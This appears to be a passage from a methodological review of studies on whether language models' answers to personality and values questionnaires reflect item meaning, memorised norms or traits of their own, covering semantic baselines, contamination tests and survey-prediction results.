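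For three of the cross-encoders, Kainz and colleagues also tested an embedding model built from the same base model. With English items, the embedding model explained more of the variance in two cases (49 percent against 1, and 41 against 28) and less in the third (12 against 29). With German items, one embedding model did much better than its cross-encoder, one did much worse and one did about the same. These percentages are imprecise because five traits and six disorder traits give only 30 averages, but they show no consistent advantage for cross-encoders.

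Kainz and colleagues predicted the absolute values of correlations, so their results do not show whether a model gets the sign right. They chose models trained to rate similarity or to find relevant documents, not to recognise contradictions. The more accurate signs in Yanitski and Westbury's analysis therefore probably come from the training on contradictions, although neither study tested this directly.

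### Human values

Schwartz's circle of values is a more favourable case for SQuID because its opposed values compete without negating each other. For example, a person could value both forming their own views and following rules. The items also share much of their wording, since they typically begin "It is important to him" or "It is important to her". Subtracting the average removes this common part.

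Pellert and colleagues embedded the 57 items with the model Linq-Embed-Mistral, subtracted the average, and then averaged the three items for each of the 19 values. They correlated the resulting vectors for all 171 pairs of values. The human data came from Schwartz and Cieciuch's survey of 53,472 people in 32 language versions, reported in *Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (2021). Across the pairs, the similarities from the embeddings correlated at .74 with those in the pooled human data (95 percent interval .66 to .80), which is 55 percent of the variance. This figure is for averaged items, so it is not directly comparable with those for single Big Five items.

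They also drew a map of the values from each set of similarities. Such a map has no fixed orientation, so they rotated and reflected the embedding map to fit the human one as closely as possible. The congruence was .88 for the horizontal positions, which is within the usual range for fair similarity, and .82 for the vertical ones, which is just below it. As the theory predicts, concern for other people and nature lay roughly opposite power, and self-direction roughly opposite conformity.

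These results come from the best of five embedding models. The next best reached congruences of .72 and .78, and each of the other three had at least one below .60. The model fine-tuned on people's answers to personality items reached congruences of only .53 and .26, so this training did not carry over to values.

Pellert and colleagues compared their results with two random baselines. In one, they replaced each item's embedding with random numbers and computed Cronbach's alpha for each value. The average was −.05, compared with .77 for the real embeddings and .70 for people. The algebra of centring accounts for the slightly negative figure. With 57 items of equal length, the average correlation is −1/56 = −.018, and for three items that gives an alpha of

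3 × (−.018) / (1 + 2 × (−.018)) = −.056

In the other baseline, they rotated random vectors to fit each other and found that congruences as high as theirs would arise by chance less than once in a thousand. Both baselines are easy to beat because random numbers contain no groups of related items. A stricter test would keep the embedding map, shuffle the names of the 19 values on it, and rotate it again.

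Centring guarantees some negative similarities here too, because each value averages three of the 57 items, so the 19 value vectors also sum to zero. But this guarantee cannot have produced the correlation of .74. The correlation depends on which pairs have relatively high or low similarities, and adding .3 to every similarity would not change it. A correlation of .74 means that SQuID does fairly well at making the right pairs of values negative, since these tend to be the pairs with the lowest correlations in people's answers.

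The human ratings may also have been centred. Researchers who study values often subtract each person's average rating from all of that person's ratings, because some people call almost everything important. SQuID does the same with the coordinates of an embedding in place of people, and both operations force some correlations to be negative. Pellert and colleagues used a correlation matrix published by Schwartz and Cieciuch and do not state whether the underlying ratings were centred. If they were, centring partly explains why both datasets contain negative correlations, but their agreement about which values are opposed would still need an explanation.

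Meaning in a narrow sense may not be the best explanation, because nothing in the definition of power rules out a concern for nature. Writers may seldom praise both in the same text, and an embedding model could learn this from what people write about their aims. It could also have learned it from descriptions of Schwartz's theory, since the questionnaire is available online, although Pellert and colleagues doubt that this matters much.

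### Consistent answers to opposed items

A language model that answers opposed items consistently, for example by agreeing with "I am the life of the party" and disagreeing with "I keep in the background", must be using more than raw cosine similarity. By Hommel and Arslan's figures, a rule that copied the answer from the most similar item would copy it from the opposite statement before the compatible one, and would give both items in the example the same rating.

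Correcting for opposed items only requires detecting contradictions, and a fairly small cross-encoder can do that without having any personality to report. A semantic baseline made from raw cosines is therefore too easy to beat on questionnaires with many reverse-keyed items, because a language model could outperform it just by handling the word "don't" correctly. A fair baseline has to include contradiction, which is part of what the items mean and so falls under premise 2 of the argument.

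A model could also answer a well-known questionnaire consistently because it has memorised the scoring key. Newly written pairs of opposed statements have no existing key, so they would help to distinguish memorisation from understanding. Consistent answers to the new pairs would show that the model understands the statements, but not that it has a trait. Fifty models could all answer every pair consistently and describe themselves as equally outgoing. Evidence of a trait would have to come from lasting differences between models in which statement of each pair they accept.

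## What models know about published questionnaires

A model could have memorised the wording of a questionnaire's items, its scoring key, or its published correlations. The wording by itself gives no factor structure. The published correlations contain more than the key, including how strongly the items go together and how the traits relate to each other. A model may remember one of these and not the others, so Premise 2 needs separate evidence for each.

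### Five memory tests

Han and colleagues tested 21 models on the BFI, a 40-item questionnaire on Schwartz's values (PVQ-40), the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ), which covers concerns such as fairness and loyalty, and the Short Dark Triad (SD-3), which measures narcissism, psychopathy and manipulativeness. They set five tasks:

1. Write out an item, given only the questionnaire's name and the item's number. The score is the cosine similarity between the model's text and the real item.
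2. Fill in the most informative word of an item, which the researchers had blanked out.
3. Name the dimension that an item measures. The score, F1, combines how often the model is right when it names a dimension with how many of that dimension's items it finds.
4. State how many points each answer option earns.
5. Choose the option that would produce a given score.

| Task | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 | Comparison |
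|---|---|---|---|
| Item from its number (similarity) | .31 | .56 | .32 for a definition of the trait |
| Missing word (share correct) | .39 | .79 | .16 to .41 for weak models, depending on the questionnaire |
| Dimension (F1) | .94 | 1.00 | .20 for guessing on the BFI |
| Points per option (average error) | .44 | .01 | 1.60 for guessing on a five-point scale |
| Target score (average error) | .45 | .10 | 1.73 for guessing on a five-point scale |

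The first row gives little reason to think that the average model has memorized the items. A plain definition of the trait, such as a list of adjectives for conscientiousness, is as similar to the real item as the average model's attempt. The comparison puts the models at a slight disadvantage, because the definition is always for the right trait, while a model has to infer the trait from a number. But a made-up sentence in the style of a questionnaire might well score higher than a list of adjectives, and the models would then compare less well.

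The averages also hide large differences between questionnaires.

| Questionnaire | Definition of the trait | Average of 21 models | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFI | .32 | .36 | .67 |
| PVQ-40 | .41 | .37 | .54 |
| MFQ | .30 | .17 | .31 |
| SD-3 | .19 | .24 | .70 |

Han and colleagues conclude that models know the BFI and the values questionnaire best, and note that researchers cite these two most often. For item recall, that ranking holds only if the definitions are not used as a baseline. The average model does slightly better than the definitions on the BFI and the SD-3, and worse on the other two questionnaires.

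GPT-5 has almost certainly memorised the BFI. Another model graded how closely each attempt to reproduce an item matched the real one in meaning, on a scale from 1 to 6. GPT-5 averaged 5.74, while 17 of the 21 models averaged about 2 or less. GPT-5 also correctly filled in 84 percent of the missing words on the BFI, which would be hard to do by guessing because hundreds of adjectives could complete "I see myself as someone who is".

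A low score on the first task doesn't show that a model wasn't trained on the items. On the MFQ, GPT-5's attempts were no closer to the real items than the definitions were, yet it supplied 81 percent of the missing words. It may have learned the items without learning their numbers. Refusals make the first task even harder to interpret, because Han and colleagues scored only the attempts in which a model wrote something. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the highest recall score of any model on the MFQ, .95, but it refused 93 of 96 requests, so the score is based on three answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 130 of 132 requests for BFI items but still filled in 73 percent of the missing words.

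### Scoring keys that a reader could work out

Han and colleagues also count the tasks on dimensions and points as tests of memory. Models score much higher on these tasks, but a model that understands the items could work out most of the answers without remembering the key. The instructions for the points task even named the trait and reminded the model to reverse the score where necessary.

*GenPT* (2026) uses a better criterion. It tested models on the pictures of the Thematic Apperception Test, a personality test in which people make up stories about ambiguous scenes. An answer counts as evidence of memory only if an intelligent person could not have given it without already knowing the picture. The card's number is one such answer. By this standard, *GenPT* found strong signs that the models had seen the test, and it recommends using new pictures.

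GPT-5's performance at filling in missing words in the BFI meets this standard. The F1 of .94 for naming dimensions does not, because Han and colleagues didn't test the same models on newly written items that they could not have seen. The result can still support Premise 2, because if a model can work out the key from the items, it has the information in the key whether or not it ever read it. But in that case the information comes from the items' meaning, and memorised norms are not a separate source of structure.

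The fifth task shows that a capable model can produce any profile on request. GPT-5 made no errors on the BFI when asked for the lowest, middle or highest score on each item. This is a reason for caution about any flattering profile in a model's answers, but it is not evidence that a model adjusts its answers to reach a particular score or factor structure without being asked.

Llama 3.1 405B had an average error of 2.25 points on the BFI in the fourth task, well above the 1.60 expected from guessing and close to the 2.4 that would result from reversing every score. The model probably numbered most of the options in the wrong direction, and that kind of mistake is weak evidence about whether it knows the key. This odd result is worth checking before anyone relies on the averages.

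### Ways to separate memory from meaning

*Evidence of conceptual mastery in the application of rules* (2025) examines how models judge whether someone has broken a rule. It compares testing models on material they may have seen in training to setting an exam that repeats the homework questions. A student could do well by learning the material or by memorising the answers, and a teacher can find out which only by asking new questions. The study therefore used new cases that were not online before the models' training ended. Such checks are uncommon in research that uses models to simulate people. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) cites a review in which only one of 53 studies had compared models' predictions with people's on new scenarios.

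One way to test whether a model relies on remembering particular questionnaire items is to write new ones, collect people's answers, and see whether the model's answers are still as human-like. If it does rely on memory of the items, it should do worse. However, a new item such as "I look forward to big gatherings" is so obviously about extraversion that a model could still answer it by applying what it has read about extraverts. New wording therefore doesn't rule out the use of remembered theory. The same limitation applies to *Large language models as psychometric laboratories?*, in which Carpi and De Vincenzo (2026) compared GPT's answers with those of 111 Italian students on a Big Five questionnaire that GPT had written. They describe their evidence as cautionary.

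Paraphrasing takes less work, because the original items already have human data. In *Evaluating Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Bhandari, Naseem and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o reword five personality questionnaires to avoid contamination. They kept a new version if its cosine similarity to the original was at least .7 and reworked it otherwise. They reported five models' scores on the reworded items but not on the originals, so the study cannot show whether memory affected the scores. The threshold is also a weak safeguard because the embeddings of opposite statements can be very similar, so a paraphrase that accidentally turned "is relaxed" into "is rarely relaxed" could pass.

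Translating a questionnaire can work like paraphrasing it. *Plausible but Not Valid* asked 37 models to recall the published Lithuanian wording of its items, and 22 never produced anything close to it. Some models answered that they could not recall an item, while others invented a plausible Lithuanian sentence on the right subject. The study concludes that memory of this wording does not explain the models' human-like answers. On items about attitudes to change, all 31 models that took the survey twice also gave opposite answers to opposed statements, as a careful person would. But one model, when asked for an item, began to describe the structure of the work-performance questionnaire and correctly gave its number of items. A model can evidently have learned a questionnaire's structure without learning the wording that respondents read, so translation does not protect against a memorised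 key.

A questionnaire that psychologists have used but never released avoids some of these problems, because models could not have learned its scoring key or statistics, and human answers already exist. But it has to resemble the published questionnaire closely in other ways. Otherwise, a model might do worse on it because the items are vaguer or the respondents more varied.

Altering the scoring key tests memory more directly. Suppose researchers tell a model that a new edition of the 50-item Big Five questionnaire counts "I have a rich vocabulary" towards conscientiousness, and then ask it to score a set of answers. If its memory of the published key interferes, its mistakes will lean towards openness, the trait that key assigns to the item, rather than going in all directions as they would if the model only followed instructions.

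The published key can serve the same purpose unaltered if some of its entries are surprising. Suppose that 40 percent of readers untrained in psychology assign the vocabulary item to openness, and that on other items a model agrees with these readers about as often as they agree with each other. If the model chooses openness every time for items of this kind, understanding probably doesn't explain the whole difference between the model and the readers. The readers' answers would provide the comparison that the .94 figure lacks.

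### Questionnaires made from a psychiatric manual and an astrology book

The most ambitious use of new items so far is *Generating and analyzing personality questionnaires using large language models*, by Rotem Monsa, Aviv Zohar and Shahar Arzy (*iScience*, August 2026). They had GPT-4 write one questionnaire from the descriptions of personality disorders in the DSM-5, the standard manual of psychiatric diagnosis, and another from an astrology textbook. The DSM-5 questionnaire included items such as "often suspects others' motives" and "finds it easy to trust people", according to TherapyToronto's *ChatGPT can generate personality tests and predict people's responses*. Six hundred people answered both questionnaires and the BFI.

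GPT-4 predicted the average rating of each item and the correlations between items before anyone had answered them. TechRadar's *Experts warn ChatGPT isn't just predicting words anymore* reports the results.

| Correlation between prediction and result | DSM-5 items | Astrology items |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of each item | .71 | .85 |
| Correlations between items | .74 | .69 |

GPT-4 cannot have memorized these figures, because they did not exist yet. But having written the items itself helped it a good deal, as did the large psychiatric literature on which symptoms of personality disorder occur together.

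Predicting the average ratings is the less impressive of the two results. Most people claim to keep their promises and few claim to enjoy humiliating others, so a general sense of what people like to say about themselves helps a lot. A correlation of .85 also means that GPT-4 put the items in roughly the right order, but its predicted ratings could still have been far from the real ones.

The astrology questionnaire resembles the altered key. The book groups traits by the elements fire, earth, air and water, but people's answers formed broader patterns similar to established personality dimensions. GPT-4's predicted correlations matched the human ones at .69, which would be surprising if it had only followed the book's grouping. It seems to have relied more on what it had learned about people, or about the meaning of the items, than on the book's theory. The strength of this evidence depends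 on how well the astrological grouping alone would have predicted the correlations, because a partly correct grouping could account for some of the match.

Monsa and her colleagues also gave GPT-4 an oven manual, and it still produced items that looked like they came from a personality test, though they were often weak or narrow. Models have clearly learned what questionnaires look like, and looking right is not evidence that an item measures anything.

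### Published correlations and averages

The evidence that models have memorised the published statistics of questionnaires is weak. Several studies show that models can predict these statistics, but most of their results would also be expected from a model that had never been trained on the figures.

Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues (2025), in *AI can outperform humans in predicting correlations between personality items*, had language models predict the correlations for 249 pairs of items from a large personality inventory. GPT-4o's predictions correlated at .78 with the real correlations, and Claude 3 Opus's at .80. These figures are not comparable with the .46 for embeddings on the 50-item questionnaire, because the researchers chose equal numbers of pairs with negative, weak and positive correlations. Most pairs in a questionnaire are weakly correlated and hard to rank, so including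 a smaller share of them raises the result.

Schoenegger and colleagues could not find the individual correlations online, although they accept that the models may have been trained on the data. They also took the median guess of at least 16 members of the public for each pair, and these medians correlated at .88 with the real figures, higher than either model's guesses. Those people had presumably not read the inventory's statistics, so this level of accuracy does not require memorising them.

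The models' predictions were off by .14 and .11 on average, compared with .29 for a typical member of the public and .20 for a typical academic. Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the models have a better sense of how large correlations between personality items usually are. The models could have learned this from published research, but such general knowledge would help them avoid extreme predictions without indicating which items belong to the same factor.

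*Using Generative Artificial Intelligence to Advance Hypothesis-Driven Scale Validation* (Austin et al., 2025) comes closer to a test of memory, because the results for its nine scales were not equally available online. The results for seven scales of moral character were in a journal behind a paywall, those for a scale of truthfulness were in a preprint, and those for a scale of patience were not online at all. ChatGPT 4o predicted how each scale would correlate with 21 to 32 other measures. Its predictions correlated with the real values at .91 to .96 for six of the moral character scales, .86 for the seventh, .95 for truthfulness, and .88 for patience.

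The errors averaged .18 for patience and .19 for truthfulness, whose results had been available, so their size does not suggest that memory explains the lower figure for patience. Austin et al. think memory is an unlikely explanation, and note that less research exists on patience than on morality.

ChatGPT's errors on the moral scales suggest that it did not recall the published table, since recall would have produced no errors. With 246 respondents, even someone who knew the true population correlations would typically miss the published ones by about .05, because samples differ by chance. ChatGPT's average errors were larger, between .09 and .21. For example, it predicted a correlation of .46 between general morality and authoritarian views on raising children, when the published figure was .10 and the experts had guessed .05. ChatGPT may never have read the table, so the errors show that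 it could predict well without it, but they don't show what models remember of statistics that appear on many public pages, such as those for the Big Five.

The evidence is even weaker for averages. *How Well Do Simulated Population Samples with GPT-4 Align with Real Ones?* had GPT-4o answer a short version of Eysenck's personality questionnaire as a sample of simulated Spaniards. Their average scores for neuroticism and psychoticism were fairly close to those of real people in a published study, but their scores for extraversion and for giving socially desirable answers were lower. A model could get that close from a rough idea of what people are like, without knowing the published averages.

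A better test would use chance differences between samples. Researchers could take two large samples that answered the same questionnaire, one with published statistics and one without, and ask a model to predict the correlations. The predictions of a model that estimates from general knowledge should be about equally far from both samples. If they are consistently closer to the sample with published statistics, including where the two differ only by chance, the model has learned those statistics.

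Until someone finds such a result, the "published norms" in premise 2 are best read as knowledge of which items belong to which traits and roughly how strongly the traits correlate. A model can apply both to unpublished items. Replacing a famous questionnaire with a new one is still worthwhile, but the model can still use more of what it has learned than the word "contamination" suggests.

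## Model answers compared with a semantic baseline

Premise 3 is that knowing what the items mean, together with the published norms, is enough to produce human-like structure in a model's answers. Researchers can test part of this by giving a language model the same task as a semantic baseline, a rule that uses only the similarity in meaning between items. If the baseline does as well as the model, little about the model's performance needs another explanation. So far, researchers have mostly had models predict the answers of real people, so the results provide only limited evidence about a model's own traits.

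### Two surveys about vehicles

Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl used a 22-item survey of 500 people about automated cars and a 21-item survey of 426 people about light electric vehicles. Only the first survey's data are available online. The researchers kept a random selection of about 20, 50 or 80 percent of each person's answers and asked Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 Luna and Mistral 4 Small to infer the rest.

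The baseline turns each possible answer to a missing item into a sentence, such as "I agree that I would trust conditionally automated cars". It embeds each sentence, compares it with the sentences for the answers the person has already given, and selects the answer whose sentence is closest to any one of them. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl ran the baseline with two embedding models, a recent one from Google's Gemini family and the older SBERT.

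They measured agreement with the real answers by weighted kappa:

κ = 1 − D / D₀

Here D is the average squared distance between predicted and real answers, and D₀ is the value expected if the same predictions were paired with the real answers at random. A kappa of 1 is perfect, and 0 is no better than random pairing. With half of the answers known, the rule with Gemini embeddings scored .41 on the public survey and .38 on the unpublished one. In a side test with 100 respondents and half of the answers known, Mistral scored .54, GPT .57 and Gemini .62. The same models scored between −.33 and −.45 when instructed to contradict the earlier answers, so they were using those answers.

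Three models were each compared with the better baseline for each survey at three shares of known answers, giving nine comparisons per survey. The models did significantly better in all nine on the public survey but in only three on the unpublished one. With 20 percent of the answers known, no model beat the baseline on the unpublished survey.

The table gives RV coefficients, which measure how well each method preserved the covariances between items. In its usual form, an RV coefficient is the cosine similarity of two covariance matrices, each written out as a single list of entries. A dagger marks data on which a confirmatory factor analysis converged, meaning that the software reached a solution. Such an analysis starts from a published list of which items belong to which factor and searches for loadings that fit the data.

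| Source of the missing answers | Public, 20% known | Public, 50% | Public, 80% | Unpublished, 20% known | Unpublished, 50% | Unpublished, 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | .94 | .98† | 1.00† | .91 | .97 | 1.00† |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | .91 | .97† | 1.00† | .87 | .97† | .99† |
| Mistral 4 Small | .93† | .97† | .99† | .89† | .98† | 1.00† |
| Baseline, Gemini embeddings | .74 | .94 | .99 | .95 | .98 | .99 |
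| Baseline, SBERT | .71 | .90 | .98 | .91 | .96 | .99 |

Most of these figures are high because the completed data still contain real answers. When 18 of a person's 22 answers are known, both answers to a given pair of items are real about two thirds of the time, compared with less than 3 percent when only 4 are known. So only the 20 percent columns are a demanding test of whether a method can produce the covariances itself.

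In those columns, the models came much closer to the human covariances than the rule did on the public survey, but on the unpublished survey the rule with Gemini embeddings came closer than any of the three models. This is the best evidence so far that similarity of meaning can be enough to match a language model.

However, a correlation matrix can have a high RV coefficient without reproducing the right factors. Suppose four items form two pairs, with correlations of .7 within the pairs and .1 across them. A matrix in which every correlation is .3 contains no groups, but its RV coefficient with the first matrix is .92.

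Whether the factor analysis converges is a poor guide to how human-like the data are. It converged for 13 of the models' 18 data sets and none of the baseline's, which seems to favour the models more clearly. But it failed on baseline data that were mostly real answers and had an RV coefficient of .99, and it succeeded on Mistral's data with a coefficient of .89. One likely cause of the baseline's failures is that its rule copies answers from one item to another, which can turn some items into near duplicates that no set of loadings fits well. Convergence also doesn't guarantee a good fit. For GPT's data on the unpublished survey, with half of the answers known, a standard measure of misfit (RMSEA, where 0 is perfect) was .196, compared with .089 for people.

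Opposed items probably also hurt the baseline. The public survey includes both "I would trust conditionally automated cars" and "I would be suspicious of conditionally automated cars". Embeddings tend to place such statements close together, so the rule may give a trusting person a suspicious answer. Part of the models' advantage on this survey may therefore come from handling opposed items correctly, which still depends on what the items mean.

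Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl suggest another reason for the difference between the surveys. Automated cars are a widely studied subject, and the models may have been trained on the public data or on similar surveys. On the unpublished survey, with few answers to work from and no such training data, they may have relied on general similarity of meaning. This is plausible, but the surveys also differ in their subject, items and respondents. The baseline recovered the covariances much better on the unpublished survey (.95 against .74), so similarity may be more informative about those items. Matching the baseline's accuracy also does not show that a model used similarity. Showing that would require checking whether the model and the baseline make the same mistakes.

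Models do copy an earlier answer when the question is identical. In *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4.1 the profiles of 1,271 Baltimore-area residents and their answers to 258 questions from 2025, then had it answer survey questions as each resident. Six of the survey questions were among those 258, and on these GPT-4.1 repeated the resident's earlier answer every time there was a valid one.

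For 22 questions introduced in 2026, Bafna and colleagues registered the model's predictions before anyone had answered them. When the questions were ranked by average answer, the model's ranking had a correlation of .71 with the real one, compared with .22 for a baseline that used the most similarly worded earlier question. But the baseline was better at ranking the questions by how much people's answers varied (.43, compared with .31 for the model). These results concern single questions rather than factors.

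### Nine questionnaires predicted from the Big Five

Liu and colleagues, whose models predicted 816 people's answers to nine questionnaires from 20 Big Five answers, also built a semantic baseline. It predicts a person's score on a new scale as

s₁x₁ + s₂x₂ + … + s₂₀x₂₀

where each x is the person's answer to a Big Five item and each s is that item's similarity to the new scale. The similarities came from a reranker, a type of cross-encoder that search engines use to judge how relevant a document is to a query. Liu and colleagues reversed the predictions for reverse-scored items themselves.

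The correlations in the baseline's predictions matched the human ones with an R² of .52, well below the language models' R² of more than .88. Still, the baseline explained about half the variance in the human correlations, although it used no information about people beyond those reversals.

Liu and colleagues put at least as much weight on another figure, the slope of the line that relates a model's correlations to the human ones. The slope was above 1 for every language model (1.42 for Gemini 2.5) and .99 for the baseline. They interpret a slope above 1 as a sign that the models reason about an idealised version of human personality, and the baseline's .99 as a sign that it fails to do so.

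A steep slope needs no such explanation. Suppose neuroticism and stress correlate at .50 in people, and a program predicts everyone's stress from their neuroticism with a fixed linear formula. Its predictions will correlate with neuroticism at 1.00, twice the human figure, even if they are poor for most individuals. This is because they leave out everything about stress that neuroticism does not predict. In a linear regression with several predictors, each predictor's correlation with the predicted score is 1/R times its correlation with the real score, where R is the correlation between predicted and real scores. If R is .65, the slope is 1.54. In one of Liu and colleagues' tests, a linear regression had a slope of 1.55, which fell to 1.12 as they added random noise to its predictions.

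The baseline's slope of .99 is also misleading. For any such line,

slope = r × (spread of the predicted correlations / spread of the human correlations)

where r is the square root of R². For Gemini 2.5, 1.42 = .96 × 1.48. For the baseline, .99 = .72 × 1.37. The baseline's correlations were therefore nearly as exaggerated as Gemini's, and its slope was close to 1 only because they matched the human pattern less well. R² is the fairer comparison, and it favours the language models without any appeal to idealisation.

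A model can reproduce the pattern of correlations almost perfectly and still predict most people's scores inaccurately, so neither figure measures how well a model predicts individuals. For the five models whose results Liu and colleagues list, predicted scores correlated with people's real scores at .37 to .44 on average.

Liu and colleagues then examined how the models arrived at their predictions. Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, and other models marked which of the 20 Big Five items this reasoning relied on. The researchers compared the resulting weights with those of two regressions, one fitted to people's real answers and the other to the baseline's predictions.

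| Weights compared | Correlation by trait | Correlation by item |
|---|---|---|
| Language models and people | .981 | .207 |
| Language models and baseline | .790 | .087 |
| People and baseline | .787 | .201 |

The first column shows that the models' reasoning refers to the right traits more accurately than the baseline does, for example neuroticism for a questionnaire on anxiety. However, a psychology student who had read what the questionnaires measure could do this too. For single items, the models' weights were hardly closer to the human ones than the baseline's were. This is weak evidence against the models, because regression weights are unstable when items correlate with each other. Written reasoning may also be an unreliable record of how a model reached its answer.

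A follow-up used a different kind of control. Hsu, Chou and Chen (2026), in *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models*, tested 14 versions of Llama and Qwen models on data from 272 Taiwanese students who had completed seven questionnaires. Each questionnaire in turn supplied the known answers. Instead of running a rival predictor, they removed item similarity statistically, using the partial correlation

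(r_MH − r_MS · r_HS) / √[(1 − r_MS²)(1 − r_HS²)]

where M stands for the model's correlations between subscales, H for the human ones and S for the similarities of the items' embeddings. Removing similarity lowered the agreement between model and people by only .002 or .008 on average, depending on the embeddings.

This suggests that the models were doing something other than matching similar items. But controlling for similarity changes little if the similarity measure predicts people's answers poorly. An agreement of .80 drops by .002 if similarity correlates at .10 with both sets of correlations, and by .07 if it correlates at .50 with both. Hsu and colleagues averaged the embeddings of each subscale's items, and a cosine between such averages is unlikely to show that loneliness and life satisfaction are opposed. Their result is therefore evidence against raw similarity as the explanation,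 but much weaker evidence against the meaning of the items. They add that it does "not rule out broader learned psychological associations".

### Attitudes with little in common on the surface

Researchers can also take similarity out of the comparison by choosing items with little similarity in meaning. Ma and Powell (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, asked 376 American adults how much they agreed with 64 statements about public life. People who thought the government should prioritise climate change tended to agree that more guns are bad for society (a correlation of .58), although neither statement implies the other.

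Ma and Powell gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, one statement with a person's answer and had it predict that person's answer to another statement. They did this for every pair of statements, in both directions and with each of the five possible answers, which took 20,160 prompts. For each pair, they correlated the five supplied answers with the five predictions.

These correlations agreed with the human ones at .77, and at .724 among pairs of statements with a cosine similarity below .20. Similarity itself correlated at only .33 with the strength of association between statements. A model that relied on similarity alone should have done far worse on the dissimilar pairs. This is better evidence against reliance on similarity alone than the results of Liu and colleagues, whose questionnaires on stress and anxiety overlap in meaning with the neuroticism items.

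GPT-4o's correlations were mostly close to −1 or 1, while the human ones ranged from −.65 to .76. The design makes such strong correlations likely, because even cautious predictions can closely track the supplied answers. If the supplied answers are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 and the model predicts 2, 2, 3, 4 and 4, the correlation is .95. As with the slopes, the correlations are this large because everything else that makes people differ is absent.

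Ma and Powell also found signs that similarity biased the model. GPT-4o overestimated the human association 65 percent of the time when that association was weaker than similarity would suggest, and underestimated it 71 percent of the time when it was stronger. However, an estimator that ignored similarity and made random errors would show the same tendency, because imperfect estimates of unusually weak associations are mostly too high.

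In a final test, GPT-4o predicted real respondents' answers from three of their other answers. It was right 43.5 percent of the time when given answers to the most similar statements and 40.4 percent when given answers to dissimilar ones, compared with 29.4 percent by chance. A random forest (a standard statistical learning method) trained on people's answers reached 47.7 and 44.4 percent. Both were about 3 percentage points less accurate with the dissimilar statements, which suggests that those statements were simply less informative.

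For 24 of the 64 statements, the random forest did better with dissimilar statements than with similar ones. GPT-4o also did better with dissimilar statements for these 24, but only slightly (42.0 versus 41.2 percent). Ma and Powell call results of this kind a clear demonstration of social inference without similarity. GPT-4o's small difference is consistent with that conclusion, but the agreement of .724 supports it much more strongly.

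Information about party positions could explain that agreement. American opinions on climate, guns and many of the survey's other subjects divide along party lines, so a model that encodes which party favours each statement can get most of the signs right. It can use this information about Americans without having political views of its own.

### What makes a fair baseline

Whether a model beats a single baseline depends heavily on which baseline is chosen. The reranker in Liu and colleagues' study is one cross-encoder, and Kainz and colleagues found that cross-encoders vary widely. With English items, their 12 cross-encoders explained between 1 and 37 percent of the variance in the strength of correlations in people's answers. Those trained for search ranged from among the best to among the worst. An R² of .52 from one reranker is therefore a lower limit on what similarity can achieve, and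 a better measure might close part of the gap.

To address a related objection, that their rule uses only the most similar answer, Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl also tested it with the 3, 11 or 22 most similar answers. With half of the answers known, this raised kappa for SBERT on the public survey from .34 to as much as .42, but it made no significant difference with Gemini embeddings and mostly made the covariances less human-like. The models therefore kept their advantage after one obvious improvement to the rule, although no version of the rule detected contradictions.

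Model answers should also be compared with much simpler predictors, such as one that always gives the most common answer to a question. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) does this for simulated respondents. It fits the predictors to half of the people and tests them on the other half, so that no predictor is tested on the answers used to fit it. The same check would be useful for the vehicle surveys. If kappa pools the answers to all items, a model can raise its score by reproducing which items most people agree or disagree with, without inferring anything about the individual. This also applies to GPT-4o's accuracy on single attitudes, but not to correlations, which don't depend on each item's average.

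At the other extreme, a baseline can learn from people's answers. PersonalityMap is a neural network trained on the human correlations for 992,003 pairs of personality items. *Can AI Understand Human Personality?* (Schoenegger, Greenberg and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of their study of 249 item pairs, compared the network with GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus on items it had not been trained on. Using the median prediction for each pair, PersonalityMap did better than both language models on most measures. Two of the researchers created PersonalityMap, but the team had registered the analysis in advance. Because the network learned how people's answers correlate, its better performance does not show that the language models rely on item meaning.

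The table arranges these baselines by the information they use.

| Baseline | Information used | Explanation that a better result rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Most common answer to each item | Other people's answers to that item | Knowing which answers are common |
| Raw similarity | How related the items are | Matching related items |
| Similarity with contradictions | Also whether the items conflict | Item meaning, as far as the method measures it |
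| Model trained on item correlations | Also how people's answers go together | The correlations that model has learned |

Premise 3 needs at least the third of these, which none of the studies here used in full. Liu and colleagues came closest by reversing some items. A better choice would be a cross-encoder trained to recognise contradictions, run alongside several embedding models so that the result does not depend on any one of them. The baseline should also receive the same answers as the language model.

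### What exceeding the baseline shows

Together, the studies make it unlikely that models answer only by matching similar items. GPT-4o's results for dissimilar attitudes are hard to explain that way, and the language models in Liu and colleagues' study beat their baseline by so much that only a remarkably good reranker could match them. The unpublished vehicle survey is an exception, but it is only one survey. Premise 3 would be false for most of these data if it meant that raw similarity is enough.

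Published norms, which the premise also allows for, could still explain Liu and colleagues' results for well-known questionnaires. They are less likely to explain the results for the 64 attitude statements, because Ma and Powell measured the correlations between those statements in a new sample. Knowledge of how people's opinions correlate is the natural explanation for those results, and it would also explain the others.

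A model doesn't need to have a trait to do any of this. A novelist who has never been anxious can work out how an anxious character would answer a question about sleep, and her success shows that she understands anxious people. Liu and colleagues go from "more than semantic similarity" to "psychological reasoning", which is reasonable if they mean reasoning about other people's psychology. But this doesn't support the further conclusion that the model has a psychology of its own.

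The design would not reveal such a psychology even if it existed. The differences between respondents come from real people's answers. If the language model adds the same leaning to every respondent's answers, only the average of each item shifts, as in the toy model described earlier. Beating the baseline is therefore about as likely whether or not the language model has traits, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

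Those shifted averages may be the more interesting part of the data. Lehtonen and Buder-Gröndahl found that each of their three models rated some items systematically higher or lower than people did, regardless of what share of the answers it was given, and that the pattern differed between models. The cause could be a disposition, such as a readiness to approve of new technology, or an inaccurate estimate of what most people think. Three models are too few to tell which, and the correlations that these studies compare don't measure shifts in average ratings.

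## The structure that models' own answers show

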